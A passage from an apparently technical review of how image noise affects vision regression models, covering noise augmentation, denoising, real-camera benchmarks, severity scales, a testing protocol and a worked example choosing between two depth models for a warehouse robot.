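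If the edges are already blurred over several pixels, shrinking the image leaves the bound about the same. Shrinking can never improve the bound, because it adds no information. Lower resolution can still reduce the error of a network that handles noise badly, so the net effect depends on the network and on how much precision the task needs.

Kim and colleagues did not test localisation or depth. A depth model with 32-pixel patches would have to use each patch to recover the distances of 1,024 pixels, and it could easily lose an object's outline. The closest evidence comes from the PoseBench keypoint tests, where a larger input reduced the average score under corruption for one network and slightly raised it for a deeper one.

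## What changes when a model is trained on noisy images?

The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to noise is to add noise to its training images, a method called noise augmentation. At each training step, the software takes a small batch of images, adds a random value to every pixel but keeps the correct answers the same, and adjusts the model's weights. It draws new random values each time an image is reused, so the model cannot memorise a particular noise pattern. The developer chooses the type of noise, its level σ and the share of images that receive it.

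### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

Bishop (1995) proved in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that, for weak noise, training on noisy images is equivalent to training on clean images with a penalty on the model's gradient. The two-term error formula shows why. With noise of level σ in the training images, the mean squared error is about c² + G²σ², so training has to reduce both the clean error c and the noise gain G, and G matters more as σ grows.

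Bishop could drop the formula's curvature term because, at the minimum of the training loss, the network's output is almost exactly the average correct answer for each input. The differences between individual answers and that average cancel, even if some are large. The proof assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to output that average. A developer could also compute the gradient penalty directly and train on clean images, but adding noise is easier to program.

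The two-pixel model, whose weights w₁ and w₂ can be (½, ½) or (5, −4) without any clean error, shows both the benefit and the cost. If the brightness y is spread evenly between 0 and 1, training with noise minimises

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²/3 + σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

The solution has two equal weights of 1/(2 + 3σ²).

| Training noise (σ) | Weights | Clean RMSE | RMSE at σ = 0.1 | RMSE at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
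| None | (5, −4) | 0 | 0.640 | 3.20 |
| None | (½, ½) | 0 | 0.071 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | (0.49, 0.49) | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | (0.36, 0.36) | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.30 |

Training at σ = 0.1 rules out the sensitive weights (5, −4) and leaves an error of only two grey levels on clean images. Training at σ = 0.5 leaves a much larger clean error because the weights then add up to 0.73, so the model underestimates every brightness by 27%. These smaller weights reduce the overall error on images with noise of σ = 0.5 because they pass on less of the noise, but they more than double the error at σ = 0.1. Noise augmentation therefore makes error grow more slowly as noise increases, but it can also increase the error on clean images.

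### Blur length and angle at four noise levels

When a camera moves during an exposure, each point of the scene smears into a short line. In *Estimation of Motion Blur Kernel Parameters Using Regression Convolutional Neural Networks*, Varela, Boucheron and colleagues (2023) trained a network to estimate the line's angle and its length, which ranged from 1 to 100 pixels. They artificially blurred ordinary photographs to make 261,468 training images with known angles and lengths.

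They trained the same network four times, once without noise and once each with white Gaussian noise of variance 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 (σ = 0.03, 0.1 and 0.32). They then tested every model at all four levels. The table gives R²:

| Output | Training variance | Tested at 0 | Tested at 0.001 | Tested at 0.01 | Tested at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 0.987 | −0.26 | −3.17 | −3.17 |
| Length | 0.001 | 0.961 | 0.956 | −1.14 | −3.12 |
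| Length | 0.01 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.952 | −2.91 |
| Length | 0.1 | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.877 |
| Angle | 0 | 0.994 | 0.877 | 0.394 | 0 |
| Angle | 0.001 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.651 | −0.16 |
| Angle | 0.01 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.01 |
| Angle | 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.883 |

Noise with a variance of 0.001 has a standard deviation of about 8 grey levels, which a camera can produce in dim light. At that level, the length estimates of the model trained on clean images were worse than always guessing the mean length. At higher levels, its R² for length stayed at −3.17. A model that always predicts one end of an evenly spread range has an R² of −3, so the length output was probably stuck at one end of its range.

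Noise affected the angle estimates less. Varela and colleagues suggest that noise changes the brightness along the smear, which makes it look longer or shorter but leaves its direction recognisable. They did not test this explanation.

Each model trained on images with a single noise level stayed accurate at every level up to that one. At higher levels, its length estimates failed again, though no test went above a variance of 0.1.

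Training on noisy images increases error on clean images more than it appears to from R² alone. On the same test images, RMSE is proportional to √(1 − R²). By this relation, training at a variance of 0.1 nearly tripled the clean RMSE for length and nearly quadrupled it for angle. Even training at 0.001 raised clean RMSE by 73% for length and 93% for angle. There was only one model per noise level, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

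### Smaller costs in two studies from 2026

Training on noisy images reduced accuracy on clean images less in a study of telescope alignment. In *Deep Learning-Based Coarse Alignment and Cophasing of a Distributed-Aperture Telescope*, Arteaga-Marrero, Iborra-Luis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the displacement and tilt of four mirrors from one simulated image. They kept the clean training images and added noisy copies of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Averaged over the four mirrors, the RMSE for displacement on clean images rose with each increase in noisy copies, from 13.1 to 15.3 µm, or 17% in total. The RMSE for tilt rose by 23–30%.

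Which network had the lowest error depended on how noisy the test images were. The noisy copies used in training had signal-to-noise ratios of 20 to 40 dB. The network trained without noisy copies had the lowest error when the noise was weaker than that (above 40 dB), and the network trained with a 100% share of noisy copies did when it was stronger (below 20 dB). At 40 dB, a share of about 25% worked best.

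The second study, *PG-MCPM* (Evans, Mishra and Van der Jeught, 2026), also covers noise levels typical of real cameras. It measures depth with a scanner that projects stripes onto an object. A network estimates a rough depth and the position of each pixel within the stripes, and a matching step combines the two. If noise causes a match with the wrong stripe, the depth estimate can jump by 66 mm, so errors can rise steeply.

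The network trained first on computer-generated images, 80% of them with sensor-like noise, and then on real scans without added noise. It turned out to be very sensitive. White noise of σ = 0.028 cut the share of pixels within 1 mm of the reference depth from 86% to 38% on two objects that were new to the network. Evans and colleagues then repeated the final stage with noise on 80% of the real scans. The table gives the MAE for the same two objects:

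| White noise added in the test (σ) | MAE, final stage without noise (mm) | MAE, final stage with noise (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.007 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.014 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.028 | 10.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.056 | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| 0.111 | 24.4 | 17.5 |

Training on noisy images raised the error on clean images by 15%, but the error curves of the two models crossed between σ = 0.007 and 0.014, or 2 to 4 grey levels. For this scanner, noise augmentation reduces error at noise levels that an ordinary camera produces indoors. The comparison used nine scans and one training run.

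It also suggests that a model can gain robustness in an early training stage and lose it in a later one. Evans and colleagues think the low-noise real scans are the likely cause. Many vision models are trained in similar stages, with one team training a general network and another fine-tuning it on a small set of good photographs.

### How much noise, and in how many images?

In classification, making a small share of the training images noisy can be enough to improve accuracy on noisy test images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with nine different proportions of noisy images, from 0% to 100%, and repeated each setting ten times. Most of the improvement on noisy test images came with the first 5%, and accuracy changed little beyond 10%.

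A network trained on clean images classified only about 25% of the test images correctly when a fifth of the pixels were turned black or white. Adding noise to 10–20% of the training images raised this to about 91%. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 91–92% regardless of the share of training images that were noisy. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 barely affected clean accuracy, but at 0.3 and 0.5 clean accuracy fell as the share of noisy images grew.

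The gradient penalty may explain this. If only a share q of the images contains noise, the penalty shrinks from σ² to qσ². In the two-pixel model with σ = 0.1, lowering q from 100% to 10% reduces the clean error from 0.009 to 0.0009, while the noise gain stays at about 0.7. Clean images do not determine the weight on the difference between the pixels, so even a weak penalty removes that weight. But the harm to the useful part of the output is roughly proportional to the penalty.

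This reasoning applies only to sensitivity that doesn't help the model on clean images. If a model has to give up useful detail to cope with noise, a small share of noisy images may not be enough. In the telescope study, the best results at 20 dB came from training with noisy copies of half the images for displacement and all of them for tilt.

The best noise level for training depends on how noisy the images will be in use. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced random pixels in handwritten digits and varied the share of replaced pixels separately in training and testing. Accuracy was highest when the two shares were about equal. With nearly all pixels replaced in training, only coarse features were left to learn from, and the networks did little more than pick the digit whose average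 image was most similar to the test image.

Noise above the training level is riskier for regression than for coarse classification. In *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sharma, Beierle and D'Amico (2018) trained a coarse pose classifier on 873 clean images of a satellite and 436 with noise of variance 0.01. It held up much better than clean-trained networks at variances of up to 0.1, ten times the training level. The blur regression model, also trained at 0.01, failed to estimate blur length at 0.1.

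In the spacecraft study, pose is a classification task with only six possible labels in this test, so the output could shift a long way without changing the label. The noise-trained network was also trained on 50% more images than any clean-trained network with the same six labels, which may explain part of its advantage. For regression, the blur and depth results suggest training with noise up to the highest level the camera is likely to produce.

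### Transfer between types of noise

In Bishop's analysis, the penalty produced by weak noise depends only on the noise's variance, so Gaussian and uniform noise with the same variance produce the same penalty, as long as the noise is independent between pixels. Training on one type of noise should therefore protect against another. The depth scanner results support this, since the noise in the final training stage depended on brightness, but the improvement carried over to white noise.

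With strong noise, however, training on one type can fail to help with another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained classifiers on photographs with either salt-and-pepper noise or uniform noise. Each network did well on its own type but performed close to chance on the other, although the two types look similar to people. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noise types did little better, scoring 11–14% on the missing type, where guessing would give 6% and a network trained on that type scored over 70%.

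Geirhos and colleagues added the uniform noise to greyscale images with contrast reduced to 30%, so the networks faced a change in contrast as well as in noise type.

Correlation of noise between pixels also matters. Small drones often send their video by analogue radio, which adds flicker and horizontal bands across many pixels at once. *AnalogDepth* (Amorim and Proença, 2026) adapted the depth model Depth Anything 3 to such video. One copy of the model computed depth from clean images, and a second copy learned to produce the same depth from noisy versions. This training directly reduces the prediction shift and requires no measured depth.

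In tests on six real drone flights, training with white Gaussian noise left the average RMSE unchanged at 0.405. Gaussian noise filtered to match the frequencies of the real noise lowered it to 0.363, and recordings of real noise lowered it to 0.305. White noise had the same variance as the recordings, but it mostly averages out across a row of pixels, unlike the bands in real noise, which brighten the whole row. The filtered noise had the right frequencies but no sharp bands, and it achieved only about 40% of the improvement that the recordings did.

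### Denoising the image first

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and run each image through a denoiser first. This is useful if the user cannot retrain the model, and one denoiser can serve several models. However, like shrinking the image, denoising adds no information about the scene, so it helps only if the model handles noise badly.

Denoising can also remove detail that the regression needs. A denoiser trained to minimise squared pixel error outputs the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a sharp edge could be anywhere within three pixels, the average is a soft ramp three pixels wide. The error in each pixel is moderate, but the ramp looks like motion blur, so a network that predicts blur length would probably overestimate it.

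*Dark3R* (2026) addresses scene reconstruction from very dark photographs. Estimating camera pose depends on finding the same features in several photographs. In an illustration from a single scene, a denoiser did not preserve these features consistently between views, so pose remained hard to estimate. The paper's own model, made for dark images, generally had lower pose and depth errors than a standard method as the signal-to-noise ratio fell, and its pose accuracy was comparable on clean images.

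A denoiser can even erase whole objects. *SAVeD* (2025) trains a denoiser to improve fish detection in noisy video. Its researchers expected the denoiser to be less likely to remove small fish at higher resolution, and detection did improve. Although this is a detection task, erasure also matters for regression, because a depth model cannot estimate the distance to an obstacle that is missing from the image.

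For similar reasons, Amorim and Proença trained their depth model on noisy images, although they did not test a denoiser. A fair comparison would plot two error curves, one for the denoiser and predictor combined and one for a predictor trained on noisy images. The denoiser's PSNR is not enough, because it measures pixel accuracy and is a poor guide to the error in the final prediction.

### Equal clean error, different training

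Models that differ only in their training noise can have almost the same error on clean images but very different errors on noisy ones. The blur models trained at variances of 0.001 and 0.01 have the same network design and were trained on the same set of photographs. Their clean R² values for length are 0.961 and 0.953, so their RMSEs differ by about 10%. At a test variance of 0.01, the first has an R² of −1.14 and the second 0.952.

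The same thing happens with robots. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) compares versions of a model that controls a simulated robot arm using colour and depth images. One version trained only on clean depth, and the other on an equal mix of clean, mildly noisy and very noisy depth:

| Training depth | Success, clean | Success, mild noise | Success, heavy noise |
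|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| Mixed | 89.0% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

The scores are success rates, not regression errors. On clean images, the two versions' scores differ by less than one percentage point, with standard deviations of about four points, so a clean benchmark could not distinguish the two versions. Under heavy noise, their scores differ by 21 points.

A model's design also affects its robustness to noise. Another model in the same study, also trained only on clean depth, fell from 81% without noise to 15% under heavy noise. A comparison of two designs is therefore informative only if both models were trained with the same noise. Otherwise, a difference in robustness may come from the training data rather than the design.

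Model developers should report the type and level of the training noise, which training stages included it, what share of images received it, and whether they added it before or after resizing. The first version of the depth scanner's network had trained on thousands of noisy images, yet noise of 7 grey levels quadrupled its error.

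## How well do synthetic noise tests predict performance with a real camera?

A synthetic noise test might predict how large a model's error will be with a particular camera, or only which of several models will do best. Predicting the ranking is easier, because a test that exaggerates every model's error by the same factor still ranks the models correctly. Checking either prediction requires real pictures taken under controlled conditions and labeled with the correct answers, and few such datasets exist for regression tasks.

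### Object pose with real light and camera settings

The most detailed study covers object pose. For *SenseShift6D*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2025) photographed six household objects in a darkroom with a camera that records both colour and depth. They used 13 exposure times, nine gain settings, automatic exposure, five light levels and four depth modes, which trade the completeness of the depth map against its accuracy. The camera and object stayed in place while the settings changed, so one measurement of the true pose served for every picture of a scene. They collected 198,800 colour images and 20,000 depth images.

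The test set has 251 poses. Each comes with 21 colour settings (five exposure times at four gains, plus automatic exposure), combined with every depth mode and light level. A predicted pose counts as correct if points on the object are, on average, within a set distance of where they would be in the true pose. The score averages the share of correct poses over all tolerances from zero to 10% of the object's diameter, and a perfect model scores 100.

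Han and colleagues first tested three pretrained models that had never seen these objects:

| Model | Default settings | Best single setting for all scenes | Best colour setting per scene | Best depth mode per scene | Best combination per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaPose | 58.9 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 78.9 |
| SAM-6D | 71.9 | 72.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 82.2 |
| FoundationPose | 65.9 | 66.7 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 84.2 |

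The last three columns come from an oracle, a selector that knows the true pose and picks the setting that worked best. No real camera could do this, and luck also raises the oracle's score. If a model had an independent 5% chance of success with each of the 84 combinations of settings, it would succeed at least once in 99% of scenes. Errors at different settings are not independent, so the real effect of luck is smaller, but nobody has measured it.

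The results by light level help to show how much of the oracle's gain comes from better images rather than luck. With one well-chosen setting for each light level, GigaPose averages about 66. Adapting the camera to the light therefore accounts for 7 of the 20 points between default and oracle, and the other 13 depend on choosing a setting separately for every scene. Han and colleagues also tried picking the setting whose predicted pose best matches the measured depth map, which doesn't require the true pose. This gained 6 points for GigaPose, 7 for SAM-6D and 1 for FoundationPose.

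Three other models were trained on the same six objects, using synthetic images and real pictures with default settings. The table gives the share of poses with an average distance below 5% of the object's diameter:

| Model | Default light, automatic exposure | All light levels, automatic exposure | All light levels, random manual setting | All light levels, best setting per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
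| ZebraPose | 91% | 84% | 41% | 95% |
| GDRNPP | 91% | 81% | 42% | 94% |
| HiPose | 97% | 90% | 53% | 96% |

A version of ZebraPose trained on real pictures with varied light and settings scored 85% in the default condition, 6 points below the version in the table, but 66% with random manual settings, 24 points above it. As with synthetic noise, anyone choosing between the two versions by their default scores would have picked the less robust one.

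### Why the pose results are not a pure noise effect

Changing a camera's exposure or gain can alter brightness and colour as well as noise. A longer exposure reduces the relative noise, but it also brightens the picture and can saturate it. Higher gain also brightens and can saturate the picture, but it leaves the ratio of signal to shot noise about the same. Both can shift colours, for example when one colour channel saturates before the others.

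In the pose tests, exposure had the clearest effect, while gain and depth mode mattered less. Accuracy generally rose with exposure in dim light, where a longer exposure both reduces noise and brightens the image. In bright light, the longest exposures sometimes reduced accuracy, which clipping can explain but noise cannot.

The camera's automatic settings caused some of the failures. With default settings, HiPose scored 49 at the lowest light level and about 81 at each of the other four light levels. One fixed combination of manual settings raised the lowest-light score to 76, and the score for the duck alone rose from 6 to 76. The scene was bright enough for an accurate estimate, but automatic exposure didn't produce a usable picture.

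The default pictures are also less noisy than those a robot would capture, because Han and colleagues averaged four automatic exposures of each test scene to remove flicker. This averaging halves the standard deviation of independent noise. The scores may also depend on the printed markers around each object. When the researchers digitally removed these markers from the test images, GDRNPP's score on the mouse with automatic exposure fell from 76% to 4%.

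A tester could isolate noise by dimming the light and raising the gain to compensate, which keeps the image brightness constant while fewer photons reach the sensor. Han and colleagues do not report results for image pairs matched this way.

### Photographs of photographs

Classification has a similar benchmark, ImageNet-ES. To make it, Baek, Park and colleagues (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, 2024) displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on or off. They used automatic exposure and up to 64 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, and took 202,000 pictures in total.

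A standard ResNet-50 classified 86% of the original test photographs correctly, but only 32% of those retaken with automatic exposure. It averaged 50% over 27 manual settings and reached 80% with the best one. The ranking of models changed much less than their accuracy. Across 11 classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy on the originals and average accuracy over the manual settings was 0.93.

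Baek, Park and colleagues argue that digital augmentation does not cover these physical changes. In their main test, fine-tuning ResNet-50 with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C's synthetic corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the ordinary training images with pictures retaken with a real camera raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%.

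Han and colleagues, who work at the same university, go further and write that synthetic augmentations "cannot" replicate physical variation, but the evidence covers only the augmentations tested. The loss of 1.3 points in one experiment is small, and another ResNet-50 in the same study, pretrained on more data with the same two augmentation methods, beat the standard one by 11 points on ImageNet-ES. In the pose study, digital augmentation also helped less than real variation, but it was not designed to imitate the camera. Only about 8% of training images received Gaussian noise, at 10 grey levels.

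Later work from the same university, however, suggests that simulation may be possible if it starts from measurements of the camera. Kim, Baek and Kim (2026), in *ImageNet-sES*, trained a network to make ordinary images look as if they were taken under a particular combination of light and camera settings. The network needed as few as 200 real pictures for each combination.

Retaken photographs have problems of their own. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) replaced the screen with printed images, which, unlike a screen, reflect the light in the room. On this version, an exposure-control method called Lens was far more accurate than automatic exposure. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, repeated the test with 20 of the same images, their own camera and two print sizes.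 The table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifier configurations:

| Setup | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 28% | 49% |
| Small print | 54% | 52% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 61% | 60% |
| Large print | 86% | 85% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 88% | 87% |

At the same zoom, a larger print raised accuracy with automatic exposure by 32 points, and Lens lost its advantage in all four new setups. With only 20 images, the small differences between Lens and automatic exposure mean little, but the effect of print size is too large to dismiss. The way a scene is presented can matter more than the camera settings, so a test with a real camera can still be unrealistic.

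### The noisiest frames in a driving dataset

In RobustSpring, Oei and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about synthetic tests. They estimated the noise in each frame of the KITTI driving dataset and selected the noisiest 10%. For each optical flow model, they divided the difference in error between these frames and the rest by the model's clean error. They compared this with how much the model's predictions shifted under synthetic noise, also divided by its clean error. Models that did well on one measure generally did well on the other, with FlowFormer as the only outlier.

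The test only weakly supports using synthetic noise to rank models. The noisy group has just 20 frames, and half are numbered consecutively from 60 to 69, so they may show similar scenes. Their estimated noise is 2.4 to 3.5, presumably in grey levels, which is 8 to 12 times weaker than the synthetic Gaussian noise. Noise estimates from a single picture can also include fine texture, such as leaves. The noisy frames may also show more difficult scenes, and KITTI has no noise-free versions of them that could rule this out.

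Dividing by the clean error can also make the synthetic and real results agree even if a model's responses to the two kinds of noise are unrelated, because a model with a low clean error on both datasets will tend to have a high ratio on both. Under Gaussian noise, FlowFormer's prediction shift is about three times SPyNet's, but its ratio is 17 times as high because its clean error is much lower. Comparing the increases in error without dividing them by the clean error would be more convincing.

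### What would reconcile the results

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies address different questions. Baek, Park and colleagues varied exposure, depth of field and light to test whether synthetic training images prepare a model for such changes. Oei and colleagues tested whether a synthetic test ranks models correctly for mild noise in normal pictures. Synthetic noise could work for ranking models and still be a poor substitute for real training data. None of these studies compares a regression model's error under calibrated synthetic noise with its error under matching real noise.

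A direct comparison would use one camera and a fixed scene with known depth or pose. The tester would take pictures at several light levels, raising the gain as the light dims to keep the brightness constant. The tester would also average many pictures taken in bright light to get a nearly clean image, then add noise to it from the camera's calibrated noise model. If the real and synthetic error curves match, the noise model is good enough for this task. The tester could then let the exposure vary and measure how much error changes in brightness, colour and clipping add.

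### Equal severity on different scales

Comparing noise with blur or a change in brightness requires a common scale of severity, and the choice of scale can change which corruption looks worse. In RobustSpring, the brightness corruption adds 0.39 to every pixel, more than three times the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise (0.115), so brightness is more severe when measured by pixel change. But noise is much more severe when measured by similarity to the clean image (SSIM), which is 0.20 for noise and 0.70 for brightness.

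The flow models also differ in which corruption affects them more. Noise shifted SEA-RAFT's predictions seven times as far as the brightness change did (1.49 versus 0.21 pixels), but the brightness change shifted SPyNet's slightly further than noise did (2.72 versus 2.22 pixels). No single scale could rank the two corruptions correctly for both models. Shen and colleagues' steering tests used Fréchet Inception Distance as the scale, and at equal distance, brightness did more harm than noise.

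SSIM is also a poor scale for noise alone, because it depends on the scene. For a small patch whose pixels have standard deviation s, the part of SSIM that responds to white noise is roughly

(2s² + C) / (2s² + σ² + C), with C = 0.0009

At σ = 0.115, the calculated SSIM is 0.11 for a smooth wall with s = 0.02 and 0.86 for a strongly textured surface with s = 0.2. Ignoring clipping, SSIM falls to 0.2 at σ = 0.08 on the wall but at σ = 0.57 on the texture. Testers who match SSIM across two datasets could therefore be using very different noise levels.

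Oei and colleagues tested their corruption strengths by asking 14 people to choose the most "reasonably" corrupted of three versions of a picture. The participants' choices matched the benchmark's setting 87% of the time. This suggests that the settings match human judgement, but a network may react differently from people.

Human judgement of image quality is a poor guide to network accuracy, according to *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025). For each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, the paper compares average image quality with the accuracy of three classifiers. It measures quality with four common metrics that need no clean reference image. The rank correlation was between 0.01 and 0.43.

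A metric that accounted for the task did much better. Drenkow and Unberath gave a CLIP model the names of the possible classes and used its confidence as the quality score. The rank correlation was between 0.74 and 0.96, depending on how they calculated confidence. The prediction was much weaker for individual images. The experiments covered only classification and excluded SSIM because it needs a clean reference image.

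For regression, the closest equivalent would be the prediction shift of a separate reference model trained for the same task. A test for a particular camera can instead set σ in physical units, based on the camera's gain and the light in the scene, which avoids having to decide how much blur equals how much noise.

### A test protocol

The following protocol is for a camera whose raw images are accessible.

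1. **Calibrate the noise.** Measure a and b in the formula a·x + b at each gain setting the device will use. Koren (2026), in *Image Sensor Noise Model for Image System Simulation*, derives a noise model from as little as one raw picture of a test chart with a wide range of grey tones. Check the result on a textured scene as well.

2. **Add noise before the image processing.** Record the test scenes as raw files in good light at the lowest gain, then add noise and run the camera's usual processing. The recordings already contain some noise, with variance a₀·x + b₀, so add only the difference, (a − a₀)·x + (b − b₀). If only finished photographs are available, use noise with realistic correlation between pixels.

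3. **Cover the operating range.** Test the original recordings and each gain setting in use, plus one above that range to see how the model fails. Space the levels by σ or gain instead of arbitrary severity numbers.

4. **Repeat with different random seeds.** Give every model the same noisy images, so that differences between models do not come from the noise. Calculate the uncertainty over scenes rather than frames, since neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. When comparing designs or training methods, train each model several times as well.

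5. **Report the whole curve.** At each level, give the error against the true answer and the prediction shift, alongside the clean error. Include the share of missed objects and the share of errors above the limit that the application can tolerate.

6. **Check against real pictures.** Fix the camera and the object, measure the true answer once, and photograph the scene at several light levels with the device's normal automatic settings. If the real error is much higher than the synthetic error at the same gain, look for problems with exposure, colour or motion blur.

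### Choosing between two depth models

Suppose a warehouse robot estimates its distance to a shelf and must not be wrong by more than 20 cm. It has the example camera that saturates at 10,000 electrons. In dimmer areas, the camera raises its gain to 4, 16 or 64 times the lowest setting. The robot's log shows how often it uses each one, and the protocol gives the RMSE of two invented models, A and B:

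| Camera gain | σ at mid-grey | Share of operating time | RMSE of model A | RMSE of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.007 | 50% | 4.5 cm | 6.0 cm |
| 4× | 0.014 | 25% | 5.8 cm | 6.1 cm |
| 16× | 0.029 | 20% | 9.6 cm | 6.4 cm |
| 64× | 0.060 | 5% | 18.4 cm | 7.7 cm |

Model B is the better choice because its overall RMSE is 6.2 cm, compared with 7.3 cm for Model A, even though A is more accurate for 75% of the operating time. To calculate each model's overall RMSE, we square its RMSE at each gain, multiply by the share of time spent at that gain, add the results and take the square root.

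The difference between A and B is larger for errors above the 20 cm limit. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, A's error exceeds the limit in 2.1% of predictions and B's in 0.15%. At the highest gain, A's error exceeds it in 28% of predictions. Real errors often include more large misses than a normal distribution, so a tester should count the errors above the limit directly.

The choice depends on where the robot works. Suppose a brighter warehouse keeps the camera at the lowest gain 70% of the time, at 4× for 25% and at 16× for 5%. A then has the lower overall RMSE (5.2 cm versus 6.0 cm), but A exceeds the limit about twice as often as B (0.2% versus 0.1%) because nearly all of A's large errors occur in the darkest areas. If the limit is a safety requirement, B is the better choice in both warehouses.

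The robot could also switch between the models, since the camera reports its gain with every picture. Using A at the two lower gains and B at the two higher ones gives an overall RMSE of 5.4 cm in the first warehouse, better than either model alone. Adding a lamp might be simpler. If the lamp kept the gain at 4× or below, A would be the more accurate model throughout and would almost never exceed the limit.
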